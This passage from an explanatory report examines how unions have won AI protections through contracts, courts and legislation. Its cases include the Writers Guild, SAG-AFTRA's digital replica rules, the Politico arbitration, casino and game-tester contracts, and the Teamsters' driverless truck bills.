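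This history complicates the claim that bargaining is faster than legislation, because neither was clearly faster on AI training. The writers needed only three weeks to agree on a notice rule, but they had first asked for limits on training three years earlier. The AI Act's duty to publish summaries of training data began nine months before the writers' clause took effect, but the guild could enforce its clause about three months before the European Commission could enforce that duty. The two routes also produced different duties for different companies.

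### What the guild took to legislatures and courts

The guild had begun lobbying on AI training before the 2026 talks. In October 2023 its two branches filed a joint comment with the US Copyright Office, and more than 400 members sent their own. In April 2024 the guild endorsed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, a federal bill that would have made developers disclose every copyrighted work in their training data. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it.

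The California bill on disclosure to copyright owners, Assembly Bill 412, was introduced in February 2025. When the WGA updated its list of policy work on 13 November 2026, it still described the measure as a bill and did not mention it becoming law. The legislature had finished voting for its two-year session at the end of August, so the bill probably failed. Even if it had passed, the studios would have received much of the information about produced scripts, because they own the copyright.

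The guild also supports the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act, a federal bill from April 2026 on technical standards for labelling AI content. The bill would not regulate AI training. The guild lists it as introduced but not as passed, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In Europe, the guild responded to consultations on general-purpose models in September 2024 and on copyright and generative AI in November 2026.

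The guild has supported copyright owners in court through amicus briefs, which are arguments from organisations that are not parties to a case. In November 2025 it joined one in *Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, defending a federal court's decision that training on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use. In late October 2026 it joined two more, in The New York Times's case against Microsoft and OpenAI. Phillips reported in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* that one of these, filed with the actors', musicians' and directors' unions, argued that the harm falls on "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as the companies that own it. The guild's list gives no outcome for either case.

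WGA East has meanwhile tried a technical defence. Phillips reports in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that in October 2026 the guild began offering members free use of Cloak, software meant to make a script unreadable to most AI models but still readable to people. This may help a writer who is sending a new script to agents and producers, but it can't remove subtitles from data sets that developers already have.

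A court victory would return the guild to its dispute with the studios. If judges decide that developers need permission to train on scripts, developers will have to negotiate with the copyright owners, and the studios will collect the fees. The guild might then receive a notice for each qualifying licence, but writers would have no contractual right to a share of the fees unless the studios agreed to one.

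## Other unions' AI contracts and the workers they do not reach

Some observers treated the writers' deal as a model before the writers had voted on it. As the strike ended, Carpenter, a reporter on labour in the video game industry, wrote that the win had "implications across the industry". A year later, Oliver Roethig recommended the guild's negotiations to European unions.

*Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), a study by the Washington research institute Brookings based on interviews with writers, makes the fullest case for copying the deal. Brookings thought that a union whose employer refused to discuss AI could point out that the studios had also refused and then given way. It thought unions could also borrow the terms, particularly the rule that a writer earns as much for reworking an AI draft as for writing from scratch. It recommended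 the guild's approach of acting before employers had adopted the technology, shaping its use, and continuing to meet between rounds of bargaining.

Brookings named no contract that had borrowed the writers' wording, and the best evidence of copying comes from inside Hollywood. The actors' 2023 contract defines generative AI almost as Article 72 does, including the exclusion of "traditional AI". In 2026, four weeks after the writers settled, the actors also won a notice rule on AI training that closely matches the writers' new one. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the actors' rule, like the writers', covers only licences to an unaffiliated company for a public-facing system and provides for a meeting about "remuneration, if any". But the notice rule's wording may not have started with the writers, because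 both unions bargain with the AMPTP, which had good reason to offer them the same clause, and the actors had opened their talks first.

Outside Hollywood, the writers' deal is linked to other unions' AI terms mostly by timing. Casino workers in Las Vegas and video game testers at Microsoft both won AI terms within three months of the deal. But the casino workers had won their first technology rules in 2018, and the testers' union credited its own AI principles. The writers may have encouraged both groups, but there is no evidence that either borrowed their terms.

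### The actors' rules on digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA went on strike and reached its deal in November 2023, about six weeks after the writers reached theirs. Its members faced a different threat, since a studio can use AI to copy an actor's face and voice. According to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023), the deal went further on AI pay than the writers' and directors' deals.

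SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains the rules to members. A producer needs an actor's consent to use a digital replica in scenes the actor didn't perform, apart from minor changes. The producer must describe the intended use in reasonable detail. If it employs the actor, it must also get a separate signature or initials, so that consent isn't hidden among the standard terms. The producer then estimates how many days the actor would have worked and pays at least the daily minimum for each, unless the actor's existing fee would have covered those days anyway. Producers must still hire people for the background roles that the contract covers.

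The 2023 contract required only notice and bargaining for synthetic performers, which are AI characters that don't resemble any recognisable actor. The issue became urgent in 2025 with the publicity around Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected the union to propose that producers using synthetic performers pay a fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that this "Tilly tax" was a nonstarter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical. The studios had made much the same argument to the writers about AI licences.

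The union settled for a test under which producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define. They must also show that value over a digital replica of a real actor. If a producer breaks the rule, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a shooting schedule, and is counting on that delay and the uncertain outcome to deter producers. The test is vague, but the writers' Article 72 has no comparable rule for a studio that films an AI script without hiring a writer.

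The new contract also bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's power to stop production, which AI might otherwise weaken. Another clause reverses a 2023 rule that let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. The union needed a second round of bargaining to correct that rule, and the change takes effect a year later, for films and series that start shooting from July 2027.

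The actors won all this without a strike. AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) reports that the two sides talked from 9 February to 15 March and again from 27 April to 2 May. Members then approved the four-year contract with 91 percent of the vote, although TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* put turnout at only 19 percent.

### The journalists who took Politico to arbitration

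The clearest public test of AI contract terms has come from journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Staff there formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

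Politico launched two tools without giving that notice. Live Summaries posted AI-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage without human editing. Capitol AI Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers without editorial review. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and on 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes the arbitrator's conclusion that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This account of the ruling comes from the parent union of the PEN Guild, which won the case.

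The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026 the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* describes the original offence as introducing the tools without the union's permission, but the contract gives the union only notice and a chance to bargain, not a veto.

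The case supports the premise that unions can enforce AI terms, though enforcement took much longer than the word "speed" implies. Fifteen months passed between the first grievances and the ruling, by which time the convention and the debate were long over. The journalists also had an advantage over screenwriters because the mistakes made by Politico's tools were published, whereas a studio can keep an AI draft private.

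### ZeniMax and the Las Vegas casinos

The game testers at ZeniMax, the Microsoft subsidiary behind Fallout and The Elder Scrolls, won their AI terms without a strike. Microsoft had agreed to stay neutral while they organised, and it recognised their union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), in January 2023. By December the two sides had reached a tentative AI agreement covering 376 workers. ZeniMax must tell the union when its use of AI may affect members' work and must bargain over those effects if the union asks. It also promises to use AI to augment workers' abilities without harming them. Axios reports that the terms require AI to support workers and "not replace" them, but CWA's summary contains no such guarantee.

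The rest of the contract took far longer. CWA announced that members ratified it in June 2025, after more than two years of bargaining. Windows Central's *ZeniMax Media quality assurance workers reach tentative contract with Microsoft* reports that it incorporated the AI agreement. NABET-CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* reports that testers at Blizzard, another Microsoft studio, later ratified a contract that also regulates AI. AI terms seem to have spread from one contract to another here, but both contracts are with Microsoft, which had promised not to resist unions.

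The Culinary Union, which bargains for some 60,000 hospitality staff in Las Vegas and Reno, had to threaten a strike to get its 2023 deals with the large casino companies. It reached them hours before a planned walkout at 18 hotel-casinos, and 99 percent of the votes at Caesars Entertainment favoured the contract, Fortune (2023) reported. The 2018 contract already required advance notice of technology that could affect jobs. The new Caesars contract requires six months' notice of AI, robots or other new technology, and 30 days' notice of a change in how management uses technology it already has (Kullgren, 2023, *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact*). Ted Pappageorge, the union's chief negotiator, wanted the second rule because AI "can learn" and its effects can grow after a company installs it.

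Workers who lose their jobs to technology receive severance, which at MGM Resorts is $2,000 for each year of service plus six months of health and pension benefits, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold on Vegas Casinos* reports that the companies must bargain over any technology that tracks workers' movements. For other technology, the union has reported rights to notice, training and severance, and at MGM a say in choosing prototypes and vendors, but no power to block it.

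Pappageorge told the Las Vegas Review-Journal in 2026 that the union had invoked its technology protections "multiple times every month" since the contract changed (*Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*). If so, hotel workers have used their protections far more often than the writers are known to have used Article 72. But he gave no examples, so it is unclear whether the union has saved jobs or mainly secured payments for people who lost them.

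### The Teamsters' bills on driverless trucks

The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, sponsored a California bill, Assembly Bill 316, that would have required a trained human driver in every heavy autonomous truck. Both houses passed it by a large majority, according to Reuters' *California governor vetoes bill banning robotrucks without safety drivers* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, two days before the writers reached their deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) quoted his view that existing regulation made the bill unnecessary.

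The legislature passed a nearly identical bill a year later, and Newsom vetoed that too. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of heavy driverless trucks and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles was then drafting rules to phase them in. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the union sued in August 2026 over new regulations that let companies apply to test and deploy such trucks. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls the union's new course "obstructionist".

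This history supports Cummings's argument. The Teamsters won large majorities twice and still got no law, because one official could refuse to sign. Employers can refuse to sign a contract too, but a union can strike to pressure them. Yet a contract could not have done what the truck bills were meant to do, because it would bind only companies that employ Teamsters, and a start-up that runs driverless trucks may have no drivers to represent. Stutzman described the same problem when she said the writers can't bargain with OpenAI.

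Unions sometimes succeed in Sacramento. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that by 1 October 2026 Newsom had signed rules limiting the use of AI to fire workers, override their decisions or keep them under surveillance. The writers got their AI rules three years earlier, but state laws like these can protect people who have no union.

### Workers without a union

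According to Axios, unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent of the workforce. That leaves some 130 million without a union contract. Coverage is especially low in some jobs that AI is likely to change, at 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Axios that "without a union, you have no say". Schleuss was arguing for joining a union, but the same point limits how far union contracts can govern AI.

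Unions can reach more workers by organising them. More than 2,000 video game workers at Microsoft have joined CWA under the company's neutrality agreement, and the NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. But a new union has to negotiate a first contract, whereas the WGA already had one that was about to expire when ChatGPT appeared. The Politico journalists took about three years to go from forming a union to ratifying a contract. At ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, about 150 employees had been negotiating a first contract since December 2023 when they staged a one-day strike in April 2026, partly over AI (Poynter, 2026). The EU agreed, enacted and began to apply its rules for general-purpose AI models in less time than that, so for people without a union, bargaining may well be slower than legislation.

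### What an employer must discuss

Even a recognised union can't always make an employer negotiate over AI. According to Brookings, the studios acted legally when they refused to in 2023, because federal labour law treats the use of technology as a management decision. Employers generally must still bargain over the effects of such decisions. For example, a hotel that buys check-in machines may have to negotiate severance for its clerks, but not the purchase itself.

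Brookings probably overstates the studios' rights. Some of the WGA's proposals, such as not letting AI output count as source material, directly affected writers' pay, which an employer must discuss. A ban on using AI at all is much closer to the kind of decision the law leaves to management.

Unions can answer that a contract may create duties that the law does not. Politico had to bargain before introducing certain AI tools because it had signed a contract requiring it to. The writers' example may persuade another employer to accept such a clause, but it has no legal force outside the MBA. A union has to win the clause from an employer that may be entitled to refuse, and whether it succeeds depends on what the employer stands to lose.

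### Leverage, and the strike at WGA West

The writers were bargaining with studios that stood to lose a great deal. Brookings calls their victory "something of a best-case scenario" and lists their advantages: they bargained with all the major studios at once, the actors went on strike alongside them, and a Gallup poll in August 2023 found the public on their side by 72 percent to 19. The studios also wanted human authors for copyright reasons, a concern that banks and call centres mostly don't share. *BoJack Horseman* creator Raphael Bob-Waksberg told Brookings that writers had leverage because "the machines aren't good enough to completely replace us right now". AI has improved greatly since that interview in the winter of 2023–24.

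WGA West's own employees had fewer of these advantages when they struck on 17 February 2026. AI was among their demands, and TheWrap's *Writers Guild West Threatens to Cancel Awards Show* reported that the 115 staff wanted protection against software that monitors employees and their performance. But AI was not their main concern. Six weeks into the strike, the staff union sent Stutzman a proposal that it said would resolve four key issues, including pay and layoffs. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Delivers ‘Strike-Ending’ Contract Proposal to WGA West* lists none about AI.

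The strike closed the guild's headquarters and led to the cancellation of its Los Angeles awards ceremony, but the guild still negotiated a new MBA with the studios. The staff reached a tentative deal after 79 days. Their union's list of gains, in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA*, includes protection of their positions from replacement by AI, temporary employees or contractors. Surveillance is not on the list. The staff seem to have won a more direct promise on replacement from Stutzman's organisation than the writers have from the studios, but it took a long strike, even though their employer believes in collective bargaining.

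Brookings suggests sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates standards for a whole industry, as a way to give weaker groups some of the writers' strength. It also points to the works councils of Germany and Scandinavia, where elected employees can influence how a company introduces technology. Either would help workers who can't shut down their employer on their own. But both would require changes to US labour law, and Brookings notes that federal reform bills have stalled in the Senate. Most workers would therefore have to wait for legislation before they could get a contract, even though one reason for favouring contracts is that legislatures are slow.

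### People outside the contract

A union contract also gives no rights to the public. Politico's readers benefited when the company agreed to withdraw tools that had published errors, but they could not have filed the grievance themselves. The union could, because its members' contract included editorial standards. If the contract's terms had not covered the tools, the arbitrator would have had no basis for ruling against the company, even if the tools were just as inaccurate. A union may also accept a technology that harms customers in return for severance or a share of the revenue.

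Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested to Axios that Congress could base federal policy on rules unions have already negotiated. The Politico clause would be a reasonable model, because it requires notice and human oversight without banning AI. But a law would have to let someone other than a union receive the notice and bring a complaint. Congress has made little progress on AI at work. Lauren McFerran, who heads the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, described Congress's efforts to Axios as "baby steps".
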